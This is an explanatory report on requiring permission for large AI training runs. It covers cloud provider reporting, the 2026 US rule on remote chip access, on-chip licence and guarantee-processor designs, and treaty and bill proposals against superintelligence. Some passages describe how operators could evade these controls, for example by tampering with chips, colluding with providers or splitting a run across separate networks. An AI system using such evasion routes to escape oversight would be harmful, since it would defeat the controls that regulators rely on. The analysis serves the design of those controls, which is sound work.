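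For this to work, providers would have to share information about their customers, and competitors that exchange customer lists may break antitrust law. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) suggests sending the information only to the government, or using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that shows two parties which entries their lists have in common and nothing else. A provider would learn that a customer close to the threshold was also renting a lot of compute from a rival, without seeing the rest of the rival's list.

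### The 2023 order and the November 2026 chip rule

US law first tried to use cloud providers as a source of information. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, called for rules requiring US providers to report any foreign customer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and could use it for malicious cyber activity. The Department of Commerce then proposed that providers verify the identity of all foreign customers. Owners of clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 101,000 H100 chips at full speed, also had to report the clusters' locations. Domestic developers were to report their own training runs.

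None of this required permission. Heim and colleagues point out that the order gave no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer's training run because someone might later misuse the model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari believes the order showed that reporting by cloud providers is workable, but acknowledges that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate when customers wanted to avoid being reported.

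Export law left a larger gap, because in 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, concluded that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), data centres could therefore let Chinese companies remotely use chips that nobody could send them without a licence.

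The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, narrows that gap. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The agency decides each application individually. Data centres that already served such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue.

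According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, so the threshold is about 758 H100s, and the example cluster would exceed it. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such a company after buying the chips.

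A chip licence is very different from a permit for a training run. Suppose a data centre in Japan obtains a licence to serve a Chinese developer with 1,024 H100 chips. Unless the licence carries special conditions, the developer can train any number of models on them without using up the licence. An American developer could rent the same machines for the same run without a licence under this provision, because the rule depends mainly on who the customer is. The licence also has no technical effect on the machines, so if a data centre ignores the rule, it risks penalties but its scheduler will still start the job.

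The rule does depend on purpose in one respect, since it exempts the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use. To rely on this exemption, a data centre would presumably need to know what its customer is running, which it cannot learn from the customer's bill.

### Privacy and competition

Customers may object that they cannot trust a provider that monitors their work for a government. Heim and colleagues reply that the scheme would cover only a few companies with very large workloads, that European data protection law mainly protects individuals, and that providers could report only suspected violations. They concede that detailed usage data might reveal something about a customer's data, and that foreign customers have grounds for distrust. In 2022, Microsoft had to give the US government access to at least 42,000 accounts under US intelligence law, and a 2017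 Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services.

Permits would ease some of these worries, because a provider that checks a signature at allocation learns less than one that analyses every chip's activity. But a permit also describes the developer's plans, and the large providers develop AI models themselves. It would make sense to show the provider only the fields it needs, such as the number of chips and the expiry date, and hash the rest.

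The main objection on competition grounds is that customers will move to countries with looser rules. Heim and Egan made this argument against a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would cost US providers business and encourage China to build its own capacity. They preferred to identify large customers, refuse those on existing blacklists, and keep wider restrictions in reserve, since a provider can cut off remote access at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip. The November 2026 rule is broader than they recommended, although it requires a licence rather than banning the service outright.

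Heim and colleagues prefer common international standards, possibly backed by refusing advanced chips to countries that do not adopt them. They admit that refusing chips could hurt the US chip industry, and it would work only while the United States and its allies lead in chipmaking. Within a country, they expect little effect on competition because the duties would apply only to workloads costing tens of millions of dollars or more. That threshold would not stop a provider from delaying a rival's permit check while training its own models. For this problem, they point to other industries, where the law restricts how a platform's owner may compete on it.

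### Hostile customers and colluding providers

A cooperative provider's gate is strong against a hostile customer. The customer can lie about its plans and run whatever code it likes, but it cannot obtain 1,024 chips unless the provider assigns them, and it loses them when the lease ends. This protection covers only that provider's machines, so the customer can take its checkpoints and apply to another provider. It can also use the chips and hours it has rented to train something other than the model described in its permit.

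This protection is absent when the developer owns the data centre, as Google does. Heim and colleagues want a company's internal use to count the same way as a customer's, but the company would then be checking its own permits. They also worry about close partnerships, such as those between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon, because both partners profit from rapid progress and have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

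The proposed measures are spot checks, whistleblower protection, a register of chip sales, and operating licences that a dishonest provider could lose. They could deter a covert provider, which has a business to protect, but a hostile provider could still assign the machines without asking for a permit.

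## Licences checked by the chip itself

A hostile cloud provider can ignore permits because its own software assigns the machines. Several researchers have proposed moving the check into the chips, which would then stop working without a licence, a small signed file that lets one chip do a set amount of work. This approach is called offline licensing because the chip needs no internet connection. Its owner can obtain a licence by any route and carry it to the machine on a storage device.

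### A licence check in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version for existing chips. The manufacturer would deliver it as an update to the firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip. The check has seven steps.

1. The chip starts with secure boot, which runs the firmware only if the manufacturer has signed it.
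2. The firmware looks for a licence in the chip's permanent memory.
3. It compares the device number in the licence with the chip's own number.
4. It confirms that the licence's serial number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
5. It verifies the regulator's signature with a public key that is part of the firmware.
6. It records the serial number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
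7. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 2.

If there is no valid licence, the chip reports an error and refuses to compute.

The device number prevents an owner from running thousands of chips on one licence, and the serial number prevents the owner from reusing a licence. Secure boot protects the licence check, since an owner cannot install altered firmware without the manufacturer's signature. Older firmware has a genuine signature but no licence check, so the chip also needs rollback protection, a stored minimum version number that can only rise. The manufacturer's signing key is therefore as important as the regulator's, because anyone who holds it can sign firmware that does not check for a licence.

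Petrie's meter counts clock cycles, which every chip can track and which correspond closely to hours of use. An H100 running at 1.7 GHz completes 1.7 billion cycles per second, so for the 18-day example run each chip needs

432 hours × 3,600 × 1.7 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁵ cycles.

The sample licence in Petrie's paper allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about 6.8 days. Each chip would need three licences, so the 1,024 chips would need 3,072 in total.

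In practice the run would need more licences, because a chip loses the rest of its allowance when it powers off. If 15 failures each forced an eight-chip machine to restart, 120 licences would be partly wasted. The regulator could issue spares, but an operator could save them and keep training after losing its approval. Petrie suggests that chips sign statements proving they have used their old licences before the regulator grants new ones.

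Other designs measure something else or limit the chip less abruptly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible measures, including energy, memory transfers, traffic between chips and uses of the arithmetic units. Tracking several makes it harder to falsify the total. A chip could also slow down when its licence expires, which engineers call throttling. Ansari describes a RAND proposal that cuts an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. The example run would then take 1,800 days on the same cluster. But 102,400 throttled chips would have the combined speed of the original 1,024, so throttling is less effective against an owner with a very large stock.

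Intel On Demand requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip, which shows that licence checks can work in ordinary business. It is weaker evidence that the checks are secure, since an Intel customer presumably has much less to gain from defeating them than the owner of an unlicensed AI cluster.

### What the allowance does not cover

A licence limits how much work a chip can do but does not tie that work to a particular run, model, data set or checkpoint. An operator with 2.6 × 10¹⁵ cycles on each of 1,024 chips could train the 70-billion-parameter model in its permit, train a different one, or answer users' questions. If it had ten clusters licensed for ordinary commercial work, it could also connect them for one run ten times the size of the example without any chip exceeding its allowance.

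Clock cycles, like the chip-hours on a cloud provider's bill, measure FLOP only loosely. If the chips ran at full speed, the example's allowance would cover 2.5 times the FLOP the run needs.

Licences would still make a permit harder to ignore if the issuer released them only after the operator had consumed a permit or ticket. Each of the 20 tickets in the example lasts 21.6 hours, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴ cycles. If each licence covered only that many cycles, an operator that was refused its next ticket would run out of licensed cycles within a day. However, the chips would not detect which checkpoint the operator had loaded.

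Existing chips may not have enough secure memory for such short licences. Petrie suggests recording used licences in fuses, which the chip can set but nobody can reset, but guesses that only tens or hundreds of bits are free. If 100 are free and each licence uses one, ticket-length licences would exhaust them after 90 days of training. For the bits to last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days, the length of the whole example run.

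The chip could instead generate a random number each time it needs permission. The regulator signs a reply that contains the number, and the chip accepts only a reply to its latest request. The chip doesn't have to store old licences, because an old reply contains the wrong number. However, someone has to answer whenever a chip restarts.

### Security blocks and guarantee processors

The cheapest way to build a licence check is to adapt features that chips already have. Ansari notes that the H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips, and a manufacturer could add limits to them. But the counters exist for debugging and are accessible through firmware, so Ansari considers this the weakest option against someone who wants to cheat. The H100's existing security features protect cloud customers' data, but they do not protect the chip from an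 owner who attacks it physically.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, instead proposes new circuits. A manufacturer would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a simple but essential operation, such as sending data left or right. Each block would have its own allowance, which would start at zero whenever the chip powers on, and would use the random-number method to request more. Its public key would be part of the wiring. If the allowance ran out, the block would stop working and the chip would produce faulty results.

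A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need at most

10,000 × 40,000 = 4 × 10⁸ transistors,

or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. To use a chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, and then do the same to the next chip.

The signing service would have to reply to every block separately, so one renewal for the example cluster would take about 10 million signatures. At 50,000 signatures per second, that would take about 3 minutes and 20 seconds. This delay is tolerable once a day, but a cluster could not start while the service was down.

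Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against physical attacks, such as measuring a circuit's power use to work out its secret key. Power measurement matters less for Petrie's main design, whose blocks store only a public key and so have no secret to reveal. Attacks that disturb a circuit while it checks a signature are a more serious concern. Petrie relies mainly on the number of blocks to defeat them, and also suggests adding detectors, which would take up space.

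Petrie also wants some blocks to use different cryptography, in case somebody breaks the main method, and some to use none. In the version without cryptography, the block and the issuer share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must reveal 50 of them, which the block picks at random. After 100 monthly licences, an attacker who had seen them all would know at most half of the secret. The attacker would have to guess about 25 bits of the next licence, which could take 2²⁵ (34 million) attempts. If the block allowed one attempt per second, trying them all would take just over a year.

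A third design puts a separate guarantee processor between the AI chip and everything else. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) calls the combination of this processor and a protective enclosure a flexHEG. The processor can inspect the instructions and data going to and from the chip, and block any that break its rules. If sensors in the enclosure detect an attempt to open it, the device wipes its secret keys and can destroy the AI chip by blowing many tiny fuses.

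IBM already sells enclosures of this kind for small cryptographic processors, but AI chips produce far more heat. Petrie and colleagues calculate that a 700-watt chip behind two centimetres of copper would reach 62°C if the outside stayed at 20°C, which suggests that cooling may be feasible. Encrypting the traffic between chips would take about 3% of an H100's computing power. Repairs may be a bigger problem, since chips fail often and nobody can open an enclosure to fix a failed chip.

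| Design | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and existing counters | Could reach chips that customers already own | Little protection against physical attack |
| Security blocks on the chip | An attacker has to defeat most of the blocks on every chip | Needs new chips and does not identify the run |
| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | Can apply a rule to a whole run | The most ambitious to build, and everything depends on one enclosure |

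### Receipts that add up across chips

Guarantee processors can count the FLOP in a whole run because each one attaches a signed receipt to the data it sends. A receipt records how much computation has gone into a result so far. The next processor adds its own chip's work and passes the receipt on.

Adding totals would count some work twice. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives an example in which chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. The true total is 3,000, but if A added B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000. The receipts therefore list each chip separately, and when combining two lists, the processor keeps the higher figure for each chip.

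| Event | A's list | B's list |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | Empty |
| A sends the result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends the result back | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

By the end of the example run, the list would have 1,024 entries of about 6.15 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, adding up to 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and would take up around 30 kilobytes. A list for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, much less than the gigabytes that chips routinely exchange.

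The chips themselves could then enforce the permit's ceiling. The guarantee processors would block any operation that took the total above 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, regardless of the operator's configuration file. The signed total would also be better evidence for the ledger than a figure the operator supplied.

A checkpoint also needs a receipt. Each chip's count resets to zero when it restarts, so the total continues only if the saved weights come with a record of the computation already counted. Without a receipt, the processor has to treat the file as outside data, which could contain the results of an earlier run.

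Petrie and Aarne suggest that either an auditor could inspect the outside data and sign its hash, or the processors could reject large amounts of unexplained data until a long delay had passed. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a developer that wanted to reach 10²⁷ in stages would have to wait nine times, or 27 months. But the delay would also hold up honest developers with fresh data, so those developers would probably need the auditor.

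Because receipts follow data, they work best when the parts of a model exchange a lot of it. A developer could train several specialist networks separately and combine them afterwards, with a small program choosing which one answers each question. Each network would look like a separate, complete training run. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their 2024 report, but argue that making the parts smaller also makes the whole system less capable, and that regulators could lower the limits to compensate.

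Besides checking licences, the system they describe could verify a permit's hashes, or require a ticket before loading a checkpoint and a safety test when the count reached a certain figure. All this depends on the processor correctly interpreting what the chip is doing. Petrie and Aarne propose that developers declare each operation as it happens, and that the processor recompute a random sample to check the declarations. They estimate that the language and the checking system would take about 20 person-years, with further work needed to translate existing programs.

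### Approval by several parties

If one regulator holds the key, that regulator alone can stop every chip, and anyone who steals the key can license every chip. Most of the designs therefore allow for approval by several parties, usually any k of n parties. For firmware updates, Petrie and Aarne propose a chip that counts valid signatures from different parties on an approved list and accepts the update when the count reaches k.

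A threshold signature achieves the same result with less work for the chip. Each party holds a share of one private key, and any k of them can jointly produce an ordinary signature without bringing the shares together. The chip then checks one signature against one public key. This would suit Petrie's security blocks, which have little room and wiring that the manufacturer cannot change after the chip leaves the factory.

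A lower k makes approval faster but less secure. Suppose five governments each answer a request within an hour 95% of the time, independently. If all five have to sign, a request succeeds within the hour 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If any three are enough, it succeeds 99.9% of the time. The chance that all 20 tickets in the example run are approved on time is 0.6% if all five must sign and 98% if any three are enough. But with the three-signature rule, a thief would need only three keys instead of five.

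If a chip gets no reply by a deadline, it has to treat that as a refusal, at least when its operator might cheat, because it cannot distinguish a government that ignored a request from an operator that never sent one. To deal with lost connections, Petrie proposes making licences last for days and preparing other ways of delivering them, such as satellite links.

Licences that expire pose a further difficulty, because refusing to renew one switches the chip off. If k of n parties must sign a renewal, any n − k + 1 of them can block it. Requiring four signatures out of five means that approval needs broad agreement, but it also lets any two governments shut down everyone's chips. Lowering the requirement to two signatures raises the number needed for a shutdown to four, but then any two allies can approve whatever they like.

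One solution is to require different numbers of signatures for different purposes. Ordinary work might need two, and a very large run might need four. A guarantee processor could apply this rule because the receipts show how large a run has become, but a chip that only counts its own cycles could not.

The designers mostly leave open who should sign the licences. Petrie would let chip manufacturers distribute them but not decide whether to grant them, because refusing a customer could bring the manufacturers bad publicity. O'Gara and colleagues leave the choice of signer to policymakers. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) imagine several major states approving large new training runs.

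Ansari compares this arrangement to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons, which prevents one officer from acting alone. The comparison is useful but limited, because the signatories to a training run could be rivals with good reasons to delay each other, while the two officers serve the same government and follow the same orders. An unanswered request for a training run also leaves expensive chips idle, whereas refusing to launch a weapon normally does no harm because the weapon is supposed to remain unused.

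### How close the hardware is

According to the published assessments, no part of this is ready to govern a large training run. Ansari found no prototype of approval by several parties, and judged in April 2026 that on-chip metering, off-switches and guarantee processors all still needed research. Petrie and colleagues reported in August 2024 that work had begun on a demonstration guarantee processor. It used off-the-shelf parts costing less than $5,000 per unit, and its builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements.

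Firmware would be the quickest option. In 2024 Petrie, who did not have access to the chips' internal designs, estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. The manufacturer would also have to get the update onto chips it had already sold. A government could require the update by law, or make it a condition of buying more chips.

New hardware takes much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all the leading chips would take one to four years, and that the older generation would remain useful for the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, making 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the hardware would cover frontier training between autumn 2030 and late 2034. The later date may be too late to matter, given how quickly AI is advancing. Petrie and Aarne originally hoped for large-scale deployment by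 2027, which is why they favour adapting network cards and adding tamper-evident seals to existing machines.

These estimates are not very independent. Petrie wrote or co-wrote nearly all the detailed designs described here, and chip companies, which know most about the engineering, have published little. Ansari is a useful outside check but relies on the same papers for many of the technical details.

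Some of the necessary technology is arriving for commercial reasons. Confidential computing encrypts a customer's data while a chip is using it, and the chip can provide attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support work spread across several GPUs, but that Nvidia had suggested adding this in its next generation. Confidential computing needs that feature to cover large training runs. The feature would let an outsider confirm what software a whole cluster was running, though it would not by itself make the cluster request a licence.

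In the United States, Congress has concentrated on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for advanced chips, which would make smuggling them to China harder. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows for inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips. Because nothing travels faster than light, a signal's response time limits how far away a chip can be. If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

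The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could meet them. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. His claim is still plausible, since Ansari also expects software-based location checks to be feasible soon.

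The bill was one of three on chip security that lawmakers were considering adding to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to attach three export-control bills. The most prominent, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

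Location checks would give manufacturers experience with some of the parts that licences need, such as a secret key inside each chip that its owner cannot copy. A complete ban on sales may make manufacturers less likely to adopt licensing. Petrie hoped they would adopt it so that they could sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude, and a ban removes that incentive while it lasts.

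### The dispute over kill switches

Many people in the industry object to any mechanism that lets an outsider disable a chip. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them, arguing that such features would help hackers. The concern is reasonable, because hospitals, banks and governments may come to depend on the same chips, and a flaw in the licence check could affect all of them at once.

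The designers reply that a licence does not work like a remote switch. Petrie points out that no signal can reliably reach a shielded chip in an unknown place, so the design sends none, and the chip stops when permission does not arrive. The guarantee processor sends nothing without its owner's knowledge and can operate with no network connection. In the 2025 version, the mechanism that responds to tampering is separate from the processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Petrie and colleagues also want the whole design to be open source, which would let outsiders look for flaws.

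This is a good answer to the fear of a hacker sending a shutdown command, but it leaves every chip dependent on whoever signs the licences. If an attacker destroyed all copies of the signing key, the chips would stop for good. Petrie recommends keeping backups of the key in several countries, and using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage if one is stolen. Even an ordinary breakdown could be serious, because with 6.8-day licences and no spares, a week without signatures would stop every chip that relied on the issuer.

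The political objection is harder to answer. The United States dominates advanced chip design, and countries that import the chips will not want Washington to be able to turn off their data centres. Ansari thinks better engineering cannot resolve this. Petrie and colleagues propose that several states share the signing power to reduce any one state's influence, but they admit that a global system for controlling compute "would have significant potential for abuse", and that states may see binding rules as a violation of their sovereignty.

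For that reason their 2025 report gives more weight to a version without enforcement. The guarantee processor would only produce evidence about how the owner had used the chip, and governments would decide how to respond. This version gives states little new power over each other and is probably easier to agree on. But it doesn't serve the main purpose of pre-launch authorization, since an unapproved run could start and finish before anyone acted on the evidence.

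Critics also worry that the chips will be stuck with bad rules. Petrie and colleagues would let issuers require a firmware update about every three months, which would fix flaws but could also impose new restrictions that the owner never accepted. To limit this, they suggest a permanent set of basic rules, such as a maximum cluster size, to which any chip could return. Petrie and Aarne note that nobody could repair a security flaw in the permanent rules without the owner's cooperation. They add that the limit is hard to set, because a generous one would leave future governments little to control and a strict one would give owners almost no protection.

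The original plan would also have made the chip reject any future update that added a backdoor. By 2025, Petrie and colleagues thought this was probably infeasible for early versions. Someone would have to define "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to detect one, and write firmware that was correct the first time.

### Chips in the owner's possession

The value of all these designs depends on what an owner can do with a chip on its own premises. A cooperative operator gets some protection against theft, because stolen chips stop when their allowance runs out. A simple licence does not catch the mistakes that the software gate does, such as launching the wrong configuration, because it counts cycles without checking what they are used for. A guarantee processor that checked the permit could catch these mistakes too.

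If tampering leaves marks, the risk of discovery may be enough to deter a covert operator. Suppose inspectors examine 50 of the example cluster's 1,024 chips at random. If the operator has tampered with ten chips, the inspectors have about a 40% chance of finding at least one of them. If it has tampered with 100, the chance is over 99%. Large unauthorized runs need many altered chips, so they are risky for anyone who fears exposure. But inspectors need access to the building, a reliable list of the chips that should be there, and seals that show when someone has opened a device.

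Firmware on existing chips offers the least protection against a hostile operator. Petrie accepts that physical attacks could defeat it, and relies on them being expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Security blocks should make such attacks much more expensive, though this is inferred from their design, not from test results. Petrie and colleagues could not establish whether a state's laboratories can already defeat the best enclosures.

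Ansari expects that even a state could not alter thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about sabotage at the factory, where a single change to the design would affect every chip. Petrie would have auditors take apart a random sample of finished chips and compare them with the approved design. A country with its own advanced chip factories could more simply make chips without the licence check.

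An operator that turns hostile can also keep working until its allowance runs out. Under Petrie's sample licence, that takes at most 6.8 days, or longer if the operator has saved up unused allowance. After that, it can continue from its checkpoints on any older chips that never had the check.

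## Permission to train in treaty drafts, bills and laws

A company can require authorization for its own training runs, but only a law or treaty can require it of everyone. Such a law or treaty has to specify who issues permits, which runs need them, and what happens to an operator that trains without one. No country appears to require permission for individual training runs yet.

The most detailed rules of this kind are in two drafts by people who want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. One is a treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted the other, an international agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis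 and colleagues, 2025) contains its full text, with notes on each article.

### The treaty's size limits

Both drafts sort training runs by size.

| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The country reports the run before it starts, and the agency can refuse it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

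The limit on further training, or post-training, is lower because many existing models are already above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 of them as of mid-2025. Nobody can withdraw those with public weights, but governments could still try to prevent large modifications.

The example run needs 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so it falls in the middle band. Under the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, the developer's government would report the run to a new international agency, the ISIA. The report must include all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. The government must also give the agency's staff supervised access to the data, with safeguards against copying and a log of who viewed what. The agency can refuse the run solely because this access is inadequate.

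Nobody could read all the data. The example's 1.5 trillion tokens are roughly 1.1 trillion words, which would take one inspector about 8,600 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. Inspectors would have to sample the data or search it with software. The hash of the data list would then show that the files they sampled were the ones the program later opened.

The treaty calls for an estimate of the FLOP but sets no ceiling for the individual run. The run in the example could continue for ten days past its estimate, exceeding it by more than half, before reaching the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. A permit that capped the run at its estimate of 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP would be much stricter.

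Whether a run is legal depends on the agreement's definitions as well as its limits. Scher and colleagues count a run's operations in the number format it uses or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If the equivalent depends on the number of bits, as it does in their chip ratings, doing the example run in 32-bit arithmetic would make it count as 1.26 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would be illegal. They also treat any training of a model created before the agreement as post-training. If the example run were half finished when the agreement took effect, the developer could arguably use only three more of its tickets, because a fourth would take the later training above 10²³ FLOP.

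Neither draft's article on training has a rule for adding up successive runs on the same weights, so the limits depend on what counts as a single run. A chain of tickets would supply the total across runs.

### Thirty days without an answer

If the ISIA does not respond within 30 days, the run is approved. If the developer's government reports the example run on 1 March and gets no response, training can begin on 31 March and finish on 18 April. The wait is longer than the run, although the chips can do other work in the meantime.

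The agency can extend the 30 days as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time, so the rule protects developers if the agency overlooks their application but not if it deliberately delays. Countries may appeal to the agency's director or its Executive Council about excessive delays.

Unlike the treaty, software gates and licensed chips block a run if the agency doesn't reply. A gate could not apply the treaty's rule on its own, because an unanswered report produces no signature for it to verify, and it could not safely rely on the operator's claim that no extension had arrived. The agency could have a server sign the permit automatically on the thirtieth day unless an official had entered an extension. Runs would then not be delayed because an official was busy, though they would be if the server broke.

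### Changes during the run

When a model's error jumps and engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint, they may also skip some data or lower the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Either change alters the configuration hash, so the run would no longer match a strict permit.

Under the treaty, the agency approves a set of small modifications in advance, and the developer reports each change when making it. For the example run, the set might allow the engineers to halve the learning rate up to three times and to skip up to 1% of the data. The gate would need to check the new configuration against these ranges as well as against one hash.

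The treaty has no separate procedure for larger changes. If a larger change needs a new report, the wait could again last 30 days, which would stop an 18-day run for longer than it had left. Developers would have a strong incentive to request a long list of modifications at the start, and an agency that agreed to all of them would know much less about what it had approved.

### Monitoring and pause orders

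The agency may monitor an approved run and ask for checkpoints, including the final model. If it finds worrying capabilities or behaviour, it can order a pause in that run or in a whole class of runs. One bad result could therefore halt other developers' runs that use the same method. Under a ticket system, the agency could enforce a pause by withholding the next ticket.

A country that discovers an undeclared run above the limits must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the agency's approval. The treaty leaves monitoring details to an unwritten annex.

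### Written approval from two rivals

Scher and colleagues keep the same size limits but give the decision to inspectors from the United States and China. Inspectors from both countries must be present at the data centre and approve the run in writing before it starts.

| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The international agency | US and Chinese inspectors, jointly |
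| If nobody answers | The run is approved after 30 days, unless the agency extends the time | The run cannot start |
| Methods allowed | Whatever the agency accepts | Only techniques on an approved list |
| Who learns about the run | Only the agency, unless it finds a violation | The agency, the United States and China |

Requiring both governments' signatures makes sense if neither trusts an agency to act for it. It also lets either government block any medium-sized run in any member country without giving a reason. The inspectors are not allowed to take away data or storage devices, but they would still see a rival's training code.

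The agreement does not specify whether a restart needs new signatures. If restarts did need them, inspectors would have to approve the example run about 15 more times in 18 days, and a crash at night could leave the chips idle until both inspectors arrived.

Under the agreement's definitions, unauthorized development that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt to create superintelligence, so a mistake could put an operator in serious trouble. An operator who typed 15 trillion tokens instead of 1.5 trillion would start a run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the threshold for a ban. Even an honest developer would therefore have good reason to install a software gate, which catches this error.

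Numerical caps have precedents in arms control. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty set limits that forced countries to scrap dozens of existing warships. Scher and colleagues cite precedents like the Washington treaty because their ban would also start below the current frontier. But other countries can detect ships and explosions much more easily than training runs, and neither treaty required a navy or laboratory to ask its rival's permission for each new ship or test.

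### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bills to ban superintelligence have appeared in the United States and Britain, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The most prominent is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. Its House version is H.R. 10538.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* has a permanent ban and a temporary pause. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill gives two definitions of superintelligence. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second is a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. On a broad reading of the first definition, some current models might already be illegal.

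The pause would cover advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. The example run uses about one-sixteenth of that many operations, so the pause would not affect it.

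Under the bill, anyone who can keep the department from opening can prolong the pause. Congress could refuse to fund the department, or a president could leave its posts empty, and all runs would stay on hold. The treaty instead lets runs go ahead after 30 days if the agency does nothing.

Stan reports that after the pause, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the department's rules would also require firms to submit plans before development and get final approval for a model before deploying it publicly.

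The development plan comes closest to a permit for a training run, but how close depends on whether the department could reject a plan. The approval that Roll Call describes comes only before deployment, so a chartered company might start several runs without asking about each one. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) has an accurate headline if "permission" means the charter, which works more like a banking licence than a single-use permit.

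The bill would give the department the information it would need for a stricter system. Wilkins reports that companies would have to give the secretary access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The secretary could also redefine "advanced" AI as the technology changed.

Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty". Wilkins adds that employees could be banned from the industry for ten years.

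In September, Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The November midterm elections improved its chances. Wilkins writes that the bill is gaining support before a Democratic majority takes over, and one Arizona representative wants a pause on advanced AI to top the party's agenda "on day one". It is unclear whether moderate Democrats will agree.

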